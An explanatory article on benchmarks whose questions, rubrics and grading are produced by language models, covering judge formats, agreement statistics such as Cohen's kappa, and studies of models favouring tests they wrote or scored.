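# Benchmarks written and scored by language models: bias, missed nuance and how to check them

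## How language models write tests and score answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give several language models to compare them. In the simplest kind, each question has one correct answer, and a short program checks the model's answer against an answer key. Language models now do much of the work of writing questions, answer keys and grading criteria, and of grading other models' answers. Researchers call a model that grades answers a judge, an autograder or an "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

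*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning conferences between 2018 and 2024. Language models generated some of the tasks in 31.2% of them and graded at least some of the answers in 17.1%. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 conference papers on text generation. The share that used a language model as a judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share that used human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%.

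This kind of evaluation has several steps, and a mistake in an early step carries through to the final ranking. An invented example shows all the steps.

### From question to ranking

Suppose a developer wants to test how well chat models handle delicate messages at work. The developer asks a test-writing model for a few hundred tasks, including this one: "A colleague's father died last week. You have worked together for two years but are not close. Write the message you would send, in at most 80 words."

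The test-writing model then produces a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) includes a prompt for this step. The model receives only the question. The prompt tells it to identify the type of task and any explicit constraints, to sketch what a strong answer would cover and how answers are likely to fail, and then to write four to seven criteria, each a single question that a grader can check independently. For the condolence message the result might be:

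1. Does the message refer plainly to the father's death?
2. Is it 80 words or shorter?
3. Does it avoid explaining the death away ("he is in a better place")?
4. Does it offer some specific help?
5. Does the tone suit two people who work together but are not close?

The task and its rubric form one item of the benchmark. A grader can check the word limit by counting, but the right tone depends on taste and, to some degree, on the office.

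A rubric can start from an official answer where one exists. In *BLUEX v2*, Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from Brazilian university entrance exams, whose examining boards publish the answers they expect. A language model, Sabiá-4, broke each expected answer into yes-or-no criteria. For a question about the role of ATP in muscle contraction, it produced three criteria: the answer states that ATP supplies energy, mentions the detachment of the cross-bridges, and names actin and myosin. A rubric for a condolence message has no official answer to start from, so it depends on the test-writing model alone.

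The models under test then answer. Model A writes, "I was so sorry to hear that your father died. I will take the client calls and the Thursday meeting until you are back. No need to answer this." Model B writes 78 warm words about the father, adds that he is at peace now, and closes with "if there is anything I can do". The judge receives the task, the rubric and one message at a time, and returns a yes or no for each criterion with a brief justification. Model A's message meets all five criteria, while Model B's fails two because it explains the death away and offers no specific help.

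If an answer meets m of k criteria, its score on a ten-point scale is 10 × m/k. Model A gets 10 and model B gets 6. Every criterion has the same weight here, so an 81-word message loses as many points as one that never mentions the death. The developer then averages each model's scores over all items and ranks the models by average.

Santos and colleagues used the same arithmetic to rank 21 models on 880 exam subquestions, and the averages ranged from 4.18 to 9.10. Responses that failed for technical reasons counted as zero. Sabiá-4 wrote the rubrics, judged the responses and was also one of the 21 ranked models, averaging 8.60. The team lists this overlap as a threat to validity, and says it chose Sabiá-4 because the model is strong in Portuguese and its developer supplied the credits to run it.

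Evaluators usually adjust a judge before they let it score everything. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow, drawn from the literature, in which evaluators first compare models, reword the prompt and change settings. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026) compared the judge's marks with human marks on part of the benchmark and revised the prompts and settings where the two differed. The final judge's total marks came within 10 per cent of the human totals.

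### What the judge receives and returns

Checklist grading is one of several scoring formats. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives prompts for the two basic ones. In pairwise scoring, the judge receives a question and two answers and chooses the better answer. The prompt tells it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to be swayed by the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with A, B, or C for a tie. In single-answer scoring, it receives one answer and ends its explanation with a rating from 1 to 10.

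Either format can include a reference answer, a solution that the judge uses for comparison. For the condolence item the four combinations look like this:

| Format | The judge receives | The judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, no reference | The task, message A, message B | An explanation, then A, B or tie |
| Pairwise, with reference | The task, both messages, a message by an experienced counsellor | A comparison of both with the counsellor's message, then A, B or tie |
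| Single-answer, no reference | The task, one message, usually a rubric | An explanation, then a rating or a yes/no for each criterion |
| Single-answer, with reference | The task, one message, the rubric, the counsellor's message | The same, after a comparison with the counsellor's message |

Scoring methods vary between benchmarks. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language-teaching skills, the judge receives the task, the response, an expert's answer and one criterion at a time, and decides only whether the response meets that criterion. *EngiBench* (2025), a test of engineering problem-solving, averages two judges' scores, each between 0 and 10. Other scales are counts, such as the number of mistakes in a response.

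A reference answer helps most on questions the judge might get wrong. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then the strongest judge, ten mathematics questions with the answers in both orders, for 20 trials. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. With a reference answer in the prompt, it did so in only 3, even though GPT-4 had written the reference itself before seeing the answers to be graded. The case for using a reference is weaker for a condolence message, because the counsellor's text is one good message among many and a judge could mark down another good message for being different.

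The choice between pairwise and single-answer scoring depends partly on how many judgments each requires. Twenty-one models form 210 pairs, so a full pairwise ranking on 880 subquestions would take 184,800 comparisons, while single-answer scoring would take 18,480 ratings. But according to Zheng and colleagues, single ratings can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes.

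### Why the practice spread

Open-ended tasks have no single correct answer. Before language models were used as judges, the usual automatic measures for generated text were scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference. Two excellent condolence messages may share almost none. People can grade such answers, but human grading is slow and expensive, as *LLM judges on trial* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes, and the number of evaluations has grown with the number of models. A language model judge can also grade a new model on the day it comes out. Cost is a reason to automate test writing too, and *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives the expense of producing rubrics by hand as the reason for generating them. But *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation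 and Science, warns that automation favours testing qualities that a machine can score easily.

The first systematic study of the approach, from 2023, is now out of date, but its main figure is still quoted. Zheng and colleagues hand-wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories. They also opened Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. On MT-Bench, 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. In June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) added a column of MT-Bench scores assigned by GPT-4 to the public ranking and repeated the finding of "over 80% agreement".

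That figure describes one early judge on one set of English questions, and many later users never made the comparison for their own task. In 2025 only 16% of the papers Yang and colleagues examined had checked a judge against people. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveys 67 papers about measuring uncertainty in generated text. Sixty-one of them used an automated method, most often a language model, to decide which answers were correct, and 14 of those 61 validated the method against human judgements.

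### Reliability, validity and bias

Reliability is how consistent results are across repeated or parallel measurements, and validity is how well a score measures the quality the evaluator wants to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from measurement theory in the social sciences and links them to two kinds of error. Random error lowers reliability by making results vary between runs, while systematic error, or bias, lowers validity by pushing results in one direction.

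A judge can score consistently and still be wrong. Suppose it grades the two condolence messages ten times and always gives model B's 78 words a 9 and model A's 29 words a 5, while nearly all bereaved readers prefer model A's. Its scores are consistent, but they track length. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first would have perfect test-retest reliability, meaning agreement with itself when it grades the same items again. A larger benchmark does not fix this, because random errors tend to cancel out over many items but a preference for length stays in the average.

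Validity depends on the test item as well as the judge. Even if a judge applied the five criteria above perfectly, the score would still be weak evidence of how a model treats a grieving person over a long conversation. Bean and colleagues use the term construct validity for the wider question of whether a benchmark score is good evidence for claims about the ability it is meant to measure.

Researchers usually support a judge's validity by showing that it agrees with human labels, the verdicts of people on the same items, but those labels need scrutiny too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* traces how researchers used SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 under a written definition. Later researchers gave their judges different definitions of fluency, or none, and scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. A correlation between the judges'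 scores and the human ratings may therefore compare two different qualities that are both called fluency.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose people and a judge both sort 100 condolence messages into flawed and acceptable:

| | People: flawed | People: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: flawed | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Judge: acceptable | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of messages on which the judge and people gave the same verdict, (8 + 78)/100 = 0.86. This is only 0.06 higher than a judge would score by accepting every message, because people found only 20 of the 100 flawed.

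Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both sides gave their verdicts at random in the same proportions as before. Both would say "acceptable" in 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 of cases and "flawed" in 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, so p_e is 0.74 and κ = (0.86 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74) = 0.46. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and negative values are worse than chance. The judge that accepts everything gets 0. In the Brazilian exam benchmark, raw agreement of 89.5% between the judge and one human reviewer corresponds to a kappa of 0.69, which implies that they would agree on about 66% of the criteria by chance alone. *Reliability of radiotherapist assessment for radiation induced skin-toxicity* sets out in full a common convention in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61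 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect".

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and ordered scales, where a 9 against an 8 should count as a smaller disagreement than a 9 against a 2. All these coefficients become hard to interpret when nearly every verdict falls into one class. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a hospital checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one checklist item they agreed 97% of the time, yet Fleiss's kappa was 0.027. Raw agreement and kappa are therefore worth reading together.

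Neither number shows which kind of mistake the judge makes, but precision and recall do. Precision is the share of flagged errors that are real. The judge flagged 10 messages and people found 8 of them flawed, so its precision is 0.80. Recall is the share of real errors that the judge flagged, here 8 of 20, or 0.40. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.80 × 0.40/(0.80 + 0.40) = 0.53. This judge seldom raises a false alarm, but it misses 12 of the 20 flawed messages. An evaluator screening messages before they reach bereaved people would care mainly about recall.

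The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is rank correlation, which runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). Kendall's tau counts the pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number of pairs they order differently, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. If people rank four models W, X, Y, Z and the judge ranks them W, Y, X, Z, five of the six pairs match and tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Spearman's rho is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. For the same example, rho is 0.80. Both measures depend only on order, so a judge that scores every model two points too high still gets a 1.

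## Why a model does well on tests it wrote

In the Brazilian exam benchmark, Sabiá-4 wrote the rubrics, judged the responses and competed in the ranking. A model in that position may score higher than it deserves because the questions suit it, the answer key contains its own mistakes or it judges its own responses leniently. Self-bias is the advantage a model has on a benchmark it wrote or scored.

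*Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024) was an early attempt to measure whether models favour test data they generated themselves. Six models each generated test data for three language tasks, such as working out what a customer wants, and then took their own and one another's tests. Some tests were harder than others, so the team subtracted the six models' average score on each test before comparing a model's result on its own data with its results elsewhere. They concluded that smaller models favour their own data but larger ones do not.

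Their figures give that conclusion little support. GPT-4o had a larger advantage (0.033, on a scale from −1 to 1) than the smaller GPT-4o mini (0.019). The published average for the larger Llama model, −0.095, is the sum of its six results. The mean is −0.016, which reverses the order of the two Llama models. Only the Mixtral family still fits the conclusion, and one of the six datasets accounts for more than half of the smaller Mixtral model's advantage.

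### Three models rank one another

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, ran a more detailed study with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, then among the best translation systems. Each model wrote 200 source texts per language direction, such as from Bemba, a language of Zambia, into English. The prompt varied the topic, length and style. All three models translated every text, and the model that had written the text scored the translations from 1 to 6. The team then ranked the translations of each text by score, with 1 as the best, and averaged the ranks.

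The main results cover translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Kurdish and Luo:

| Translator | Rank on Gemini's benchmark | Rank on GPT-4.1's benchmark | Rank on Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model comes first on its own benchmark. To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues subtract the average rank that a model gets from its peers from the rank it gives itself:

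bias(i) = θ(i, i) − [sum of θ(i, o) over all peers o] / (n − 1)

Here θ(i, o) is the average rank of model i on the benchmark of model o, and n is the number of models. Claude's average rank is 1.123 on its own benchmark and 1.564 and 1.782 on its peers' benchmarks, which average 1.673. Its bias is 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.550. A lower rank is better, so a negative bias means that a model's own benchmark favours it. The bias is −0.261 for Gemini and −0.294 for GPT-4.1.

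The effect is large enough that a developer who let one of these models run the whole comparison would pick that model. Claude, for example, ranks last of the three on its peers' benchmarks and first on its own. The only exception across the four languages and three models was Gemini on Kurdish, with a bias of 0.005.

However, the formula treats the two peers' rankings as the truth, and the peers have biases too. Suppose all three models translate equally well, so a fair judge would give each rank 1. Claude judges fairly, while Gemini and GPT-4.1 each put themselves first and the other two joint second. Claude ranks itself 1, its peers rank it 2, and the formula assigns a bias of −1 to the only fair judge. Xu and colleagues accept that peers may be biased and describe their figure as relative self-preference. The pattern is good evidence that these models favour themselves, but weaker evidence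 of how much each one does. Human rankings of the same translations would help to separate a model's own bias from its peers' biases, which Xu and colleagues leave to future work.

### Writing the test and judging the answers

A model can gain from writing the test, from judging the answers or from both. To isolate the effect of writing, the team kept the generated texts but scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a neural network that rates translations without a reference translation. MetricX-QE is separate from the three models, though Google built both it and Gemini. To isolate the effect of judging, the team took source texts from FLORES-200, a collection written by people, and had each model score the translations.

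| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judges the translations only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writes and judges | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two sources of bias compound, because every model showed more self-bias when it both wrote and judged than when it only wrote. However, only Claude also showed more than when it only judged human-written texts. Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed less. The source texts differ between these conditions, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, judging appears to have been the bigger problem for all three models, and an independent judge would probably have removed much of the bias but not all of it.

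Part of the writing advantage came from the prompt, which asked for a source text and a reference translation together. A model that has to supply a translation tends to avoid sentences it cannot translate. When Gemini wrote Bemba source texts with references, MetricX-QE gave the translations an average error score of 2.73, compared with 8.49 when Gemini wrote only the source texts. The difference was much smaller for GPT-4.1 and Claude. All three models still favoured themselves in Bemba and Aymara when they wrote only the source texts.

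### Weak languages and repetitive texts

Xu and colleagues propose that the remaining advantage stems from the models' poor Bemba. A model with few words and phrases to draw on repeats them, even across unrelated topics. Each model repeats different ones, which gives its texts a recognisable pattern. The researchers suggest that a model can translate text with its own pattern better than other models can, and that it may also score its own style higher when it judges.

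The team tested the middle steps by measuring how many character sequences the texts share. For each text, they averaged the scores of the five closest matches among the same model's other texts, then did the same with each competitor's texts. GPT-4.1's Bemba texts scored 37.8 against its other Bemba texts and about 32 against those of Gemini and Claude. Aymara texts showed the same tendency, but English texts showed no clear pattern.

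In 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's, the model repeated the same sequence of words ten times or more. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, ends with a single word repeated dozens of times. Gemini's translation of that text omits the repetition and finishes the sentence. For Gemini's faulty Bemba texts, 81% of Gemini's translations kept the repetition, compared with 87% of GPT-4.1's and 95% of Claude's.

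These faulty texts cannot be the whole explanation. Claude produced none and still had the largest combined self-bias, and GPT-4.1 produced fewer than Gemini but gained more from writing the test.

Self-bias also depended on the direction of translation. It lay between −0.15 and 0.14 when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, and between −0.16 and −0.62 in the opposite direction. That fits the explanation, because all three models write varied English. But self-bias from judging alone showed a similar gap on the human-written texts, lying between −0.30 and −0.44 into English and between −0.11 and 0.10 out of it. No model wrote those texts, so repetitive source texts cannot have caused that gap. Perhaps a judge recognises its own English more easily than its own Bemba, but the study does not test this.

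Filtering texts for diversity gives more direct evidence. From each model's 200 texts, the team selected the 50 most similar to the model's other texts and the 50 least similar. With MetricX-QE as the judge, switching from the repetitive set to the diverse one reduced self-bias from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1. Claude's went from −0.205 to slightly above zero. When the models also judged, the results were more mixed. Gemini's self-bias fell from −0.400 to −0.250, but Claude's fell only from −0.685 to −0.600, and GPT-4.1's hardly changed. An evaluator who uses this filter has to generate about four times as many texts as the benchmark needs, and should still use a different judge.

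Xu and colleagues also tested for the effect outside translation by having the models write, answer and score open-ended questions like those visitors ask on Chatbot Arena. Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias in English (−0.018 and 0.005) or Korean (0.068 and −0.038), but clear self-bias in Bemba (−0.385 and −0.180). The paper also reports a stronger effect in Aymara. GPT-4.1's self-bias, however, was about −0.21 in English, Korean and Bemba, so a weak command of the language can hardly be the reason for it.

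Low self-bias in a widely used language can also mean that the test is too easy. In Chinese-to-English translation, the three models gave one another average scores between 5.54 and 6.00 out of 6. Each still scored itself highest, but by tiny margins. When every model gets nearly full marks, there is little room for bias or real differences to appear in the scores.

Self-bias did little harm when strong models ranked clearly weaker ones. All three strong models put the open models Gemma3-27B, Mistral-Large and Qwen3-32B in the same order on Bemba, and the average ranks they gave Gemma differed by only 0.05. They disagreed notably only on Qwen, which GPT-4.1 placed further behind than the other two did. A developer can therefore rely on a benchmark written by one strong model more safely when choosing among small open models than when comparing that strong model with its closest rivals.

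### Answer keys that repeat the writer's mistakes

Unlike translation tests, many benchmarks have an answer key, and a model that writes the key can get credit for its own errors. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by comparing generated tests with established human-made ones, MATH for mathematics and MMLU-Pro for language understanding, which avoided the problem of biased peers.

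Their measure adjusts for difficulty by dividing a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own test minus the same ratio on the human-made test. If a model gets 66% on its own test and the reference models average 60%, its ratio is 1.10. If it gets 50% on the human-made test and the reference models also average 50%, its ratio there is 1.00, so its self-bias is 0.10. A positive number here means the model favours itself, which a negative number indicated in the translation study. Across seven models from 2024 and 2025, average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

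The human tests are also an imperfect standard. Some models did unusually well on them, and a statistical check found signs that the questions were in these models' training data. Such exposure inflates a model's human-test ratio and can hide self-bias.

Yuan and colleagues then isolated three possible sources, changing one part of the benchmark at a time:

| Source | What the model supplies | Mathematics | Language understanding |
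|---|---|---|---|
| Language style | The wording of human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Question domain | The questions, which another model rewords and answers | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong labels | The answer key to human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

In mathematics, wrong labels account for 67% of the three effects combined, and in language understanding they account for 80%. The figures for question domain are less certain because OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the answer key, which people should have written.

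The paper also proves that, on average, models agree more with their own answer keys than with keys from a pool of models. Suppose there are T models and model i gives answer y to a question with probability p_i(y). If each model writes its own key and then answers independently, the average chance of a match is E₁. If the writer of the key and the answerer are both random draws from the pool, the chance is E₂. Then

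E₁ − E₂ = (1 / 2T²) × [sum of (p_i(y) − p_j(y))² over all i, j and y]

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so E₁ is at least as large as E₂. For example, if model A answers "12" to an addition problem 80% of the time and model B does so 30% of the time, and both otherwise answer "14", then A matches its own key with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and B with probability 0.58. Each matches the other's key with probability only 0.38. E₁ is therefore 0.63 and E₂ is 0.505. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so models gain from consistency even when they are consistently wrong. The gain disappears only if all the models give each answer with the same probability.

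### Combining several test writers

The same paper's remedy is to have several models build the benchmark together. Each model lists the topics and other features that questions should cover, merges all the models' lists, and then writes its own questions. A randomly chosen model rewords each question. All the models then answer it, and the model that wrote it reconsiders its answer key after reading their answers and reasoning.

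The last step mixes the resulting tests into one benchmark. It starts with equal shares and calculates every model's score on the mixture. It then gives larger shares to the tests whose results correlate more closely with the mixture's, and repeats the process until the shares settle. A test that produces unusual results therefore contributes few questions.

Averaged over three subjects and two ways of generating tests, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method uses about 30% more tokens, the units of text that providers usually charge for.

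Most of the improvement came from mixing the tests. In mathematics, the merged topic lists, rewording and revised keys together lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling the tests in equal shares lowered it to 0.022, and adjusting the shares lowered it further to 0.014. Pooling helps partly because each model in a pool of seven writers faces its own questions only about a seventh of the time. In a separate comparison, equal shares gave a self-bias of 0.031 with three writers and 0.008 with seven. An evaluator with a small budget could get most of the benefit from pooling alone.

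Pooling does not remove errors that most of the writers share, because the weighting favors agreement with the pool. The revised keys were only slightly more accurate than the originals, at 89.2% against 87.7% with o3-mini as the checker.

### Keys from outside the model

Another approach is to get the answer key from a source other than the model. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for the 3,920 programming problems in *AutoCodeBench*. For each one, the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote a working program and inputs to test it. The team ran the program to get the correct outputs, and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a problem to match the program. Running code is a much stronger check than a model's opinion, although human reviewers judged only 87.6% of a sample of the problems valid.

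DeepSeek models could still find such problems easier than competitors do. The team tried to offset this with a smaller DeepSeek model, which attempted every problem ten times, and discarded the problems it always solved. Another DeepSeek model, R1, then removed problems whose tests did not match their descriptions. To look for favouritism, the team followed the scores of five models on 3,600 problems through these stages:

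| Model | Initial problems | After removal of easy problems | After R1's quality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 28.7% | 36.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 46.4% | 28.1% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% | 25.7% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% | 17.1% | 22.0% |

Removing the easy problems lowered both DeepSeek models' scores slightly more than Gemini's or o3's, and o3 overtook DeepSeek-V3. R1 gained the most from its own quality check, 7.5 points, but Gemini gained 7.0. Chou and colleagues conclude that the process may favour DeepSeek models, but only minimally. Their test supports this only for the two filters. DeepSeek-V3 had already written the problems in the first column, and we can't tell from the table whether that gave DeepSeek models an advantage, because there is no comparable set by another writer.

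*SemVerBench* (2026) compares models' scores on questions written by different language models. The questions test whether a model understands the rules that decide which versions of a software package are compatible, and two independent programs determine the correct answers. No model did significantly better on questions from its own developer's models than on questions from other language models. GPT-4.1 had the largest gap, 10 percentage points, but only 60 questions came from its own developer's models, so the gap could be chance (p ≈ 0.10). The result rules out a very large advantage but not a moderate one.

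In *MentalBench* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis based on the profession's diagnostic manual, three models each wrote part of the data and answered all of it. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B did worst on their own parts, with GPT-5.1 scoring 0.355 on its own and 0.367 and 0.360 on the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on its own part, by less than 0.02. *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark about body movements in video, restricts the model that writes its questions more tightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash only fills in fixed question templates, and both the right and the wrong answers come from existing annotations of the videos. Gemini also helps screen out questions that models can answer without watching the video.

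In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. At least six models wrote tests in each area and at least ten answered them. Software checked about 78% of the answers. Models' advantages on tests from their own family were usually modest, varied by subject and were sometimes negative. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a model's self-bias by measuring it once and subtracting the same amount everywhere.

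The advantage can still be large when one model both plans the test and judges open-ended answers. In *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether assistants offer help beyond what the user asked for, GPT-5.4 did both. On the hardest type of task, GPT-5.5 led the second-best model by 25.5 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 judged a sample of 50 dialogues instead, the lead shrank to 8.2 and 5.0 points respectively. GPT-5.5 stayed first, but most of its lead depended on the judge. The replacement judges were also being ranked and may have favoured themselves, and GPT-5.4 had still planned all the dialogues.

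## Whether model-written questions and rubrics test the intended skill

A benchmark can be fair to every model and still test the intended skill poorly. Its questions may be too easy, or its rubrics may leave out what matters most. Researchers look for these faults by comparing model-written tests with tests that people wrote for the same purpose.

### Valid questions that are too easy

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) makes this comparison for two reading tests written by crowdworkers. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what follows from a negated statement. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterwards. Each passage also comes in edited versions, so a model can't do well just by spotting key words. In one edit, the fire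 also destroys the guitar, which reverses the answer. The other test, DROP, covers reasoning about quantities, such as counting and subtraction.

GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model in 2024, wrote new questions and edits for passages from DROP and CondaQA. The crowdworkers' instructions made poor prompts, so the team rewrote them over several rounds. After each round, one author checked 16 outputs against the original guidelines. In the later rounds, the model wrote eight questions per passage, and the team kept the first that passed all the automatic filters. All 16 questions checked from the last DROP prompt were valid, but only 88.7% were valid in a larger sample. The final figure for CondaQA was 72.8%.

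Sixteen language-technology researchers and doctoral students then compared generated questions with the originals. They preferred the generated question slightly more often, by 35.5% to 32.3% for CondaQA and 25.0% to 18.8% for DROP, and called the rest ties. Gill and colleagues think the generated material did well because it was simpler and followed the guidelines more closely.

To compare difficulty, the team used only generated items that an author had found valid and that at least two of three paid annotators had answered the same way. The team tested five models on both versions. A "complete set" is a CondaQA question that a model answers correctly for all four versions of its passage.

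| Model | CondaQA accuracy, original → generated | CondaQA complete sets | DROP score (word overlap with the answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 → 79.7 | 39.5 → 45.5 | 59.3 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 37.2 → 47.7 | 61.7 → 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 41.9 → 52.3 | 74.3 → 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 51.2 → 36.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 39.5 → 38.6 | 57.9 → 75.8 |

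The generated DROP questions were much easier for every model. This may be because generated questions were simpler in form. Those for CondaQA averaged 18 words, compared with 27 for the crowdworkers' questions. Gill and colleagues also suspect that their step-by-step prompts made the questions easier as well as valid. A newer model might write harder questions, but checking only their validity would not show whether they were harder.

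Easy questions make models harder to rank because a question that two models both answer correctly doesn't widen the gap between their scores. Suppose model A solves 75% of hard questions, model B solves 25%, and both solve all the easy ones. If 20 of 100 questions are hard, A scores 95 and B scores 85. If only four are hard, the scores are 99 and 97, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

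An easier test can still rank models correctly, as the generated DROP questions did. On CondaQA, however, Llama fell from first to last on complete sets. That comparison used only 44 generated sets, and Llama trailed the top model by seven, so the evidence that the ranking changed is weaker than the evidence that the questions were easier.

Gill and colleagues say generation was orders of magnitude cheaper than crowdsourcing, but give no exact cost. The checks cost $256 for the researchers' comparisons and $1,744 for the annotators' answers.

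### How BenchMaker writes and checks questions

BenchMaker tries to control difficulty directly. The system, which Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, produces a benchmark from a short description of the skill to test. The team compares its output with human-made tests on ten criteria. The figures below are for mathematics, with GPT-4o mini as the test-writing model:

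| Criterion | Measure | BenchMaker | Human-made test (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer keys | A judge's score, scaled so that MATH gets 1 | 0.922 | 1 |
| Relevance to the task | A judge's score, scaled so that MATH gets 1 | 1.151 | 1 |
| Variety of words | Entropy of word frequencies | 8.930 | 8.032 |
| Variety of meaning | Average distance between numerical representations of the questions | 0.680 | 0.668 |
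| Variety of model behaviour | Average share of models that get one of two questions right and the other wrong | 0.407 | 0.363 |
| Control of difficulty | Rank correlation between difficulty labels and models' error rates | 0.450 | 0.178 |
| Difficulty limit | Models' error rate on the hardest questions | 0.650 | 0.652 |
| Effectiveness | Correlation of models' scores with their scores on MATH | 0.931 | – |
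| Robustness | Correlation of scores after rewording the description of the skill | 0.988 | – |
| Efficiency | Cost and time per question | $0.005, 0.42 minutes | Much higher |

BenchMaker first prompts the model to list features to vary, such as topics, and to list ways to make questions harder. For each new question, it draws on both lists and shows the model some of the hardest questions so far as examples. The model writes a question, a worked solution and an answer, checks each step and starts again if it finds an error. BenchMaker generates five candidates this way and keeps the one whose wording differs most from the examples.

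The model then answers the question several times. The share of answers that contradict the key becomes the difficulty label. If the most common answer contradicts the key, the model compares the two solutions and decides which answer to keep.

With this method, a wrong answer key can look like a hard question, because both make the model's answers disagree with the key. Yuan and colleagues added the parts of their system one at a time. The two steps that check keys raised the correctness score from 0.660 to 0.987, and models' error rate on the hardest questions fell from 0.548 to 0.434. They suggest that faulty keys had made models look worse than they were. The steps that make questions harder then raised the error rate to 0.650, but the correctness score fell to 0.922.

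The authors also checked 80 questions by hand. Three had wrong answer keys and three were confusing, an error rate of 7.5%. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5% to 15%. A judge flagged five of the 80, but only three of those were among the six found by hand. Its precision was therefore 0.60 and its recall 0.50, too low to replace the manual check.

### Confidence when some questions are faulty

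Yuan and colleagues also derive a test of whether model A is really better than model B when some keys are wrong. Let K be the share of faulty questions, θ a model's accuracy on the sound ones, and p the chance that a model's answer matches a faulty key. The expected scores are

π_A = (1 − K)θ_A + Kp and π_B = (1 − K)θ_B + Kp

Subtracting one from the other removes p and leaves π_A − π_B = (1 − K)(θ_A − θ_B). The better model therefore still has the higher expected score. If the models' observed scores on N questions are a and b, the test divides A's lead by its standard error, the amount by which chance typically shifts it:

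z = (a − b) / √(a(1 − a)/N + b(1 − b)/N)

If model A scores 70% and model B scores 65% on 500 questions, z is 1.69. If the models were equally good, A would lead by at least this much about 5% of the time.

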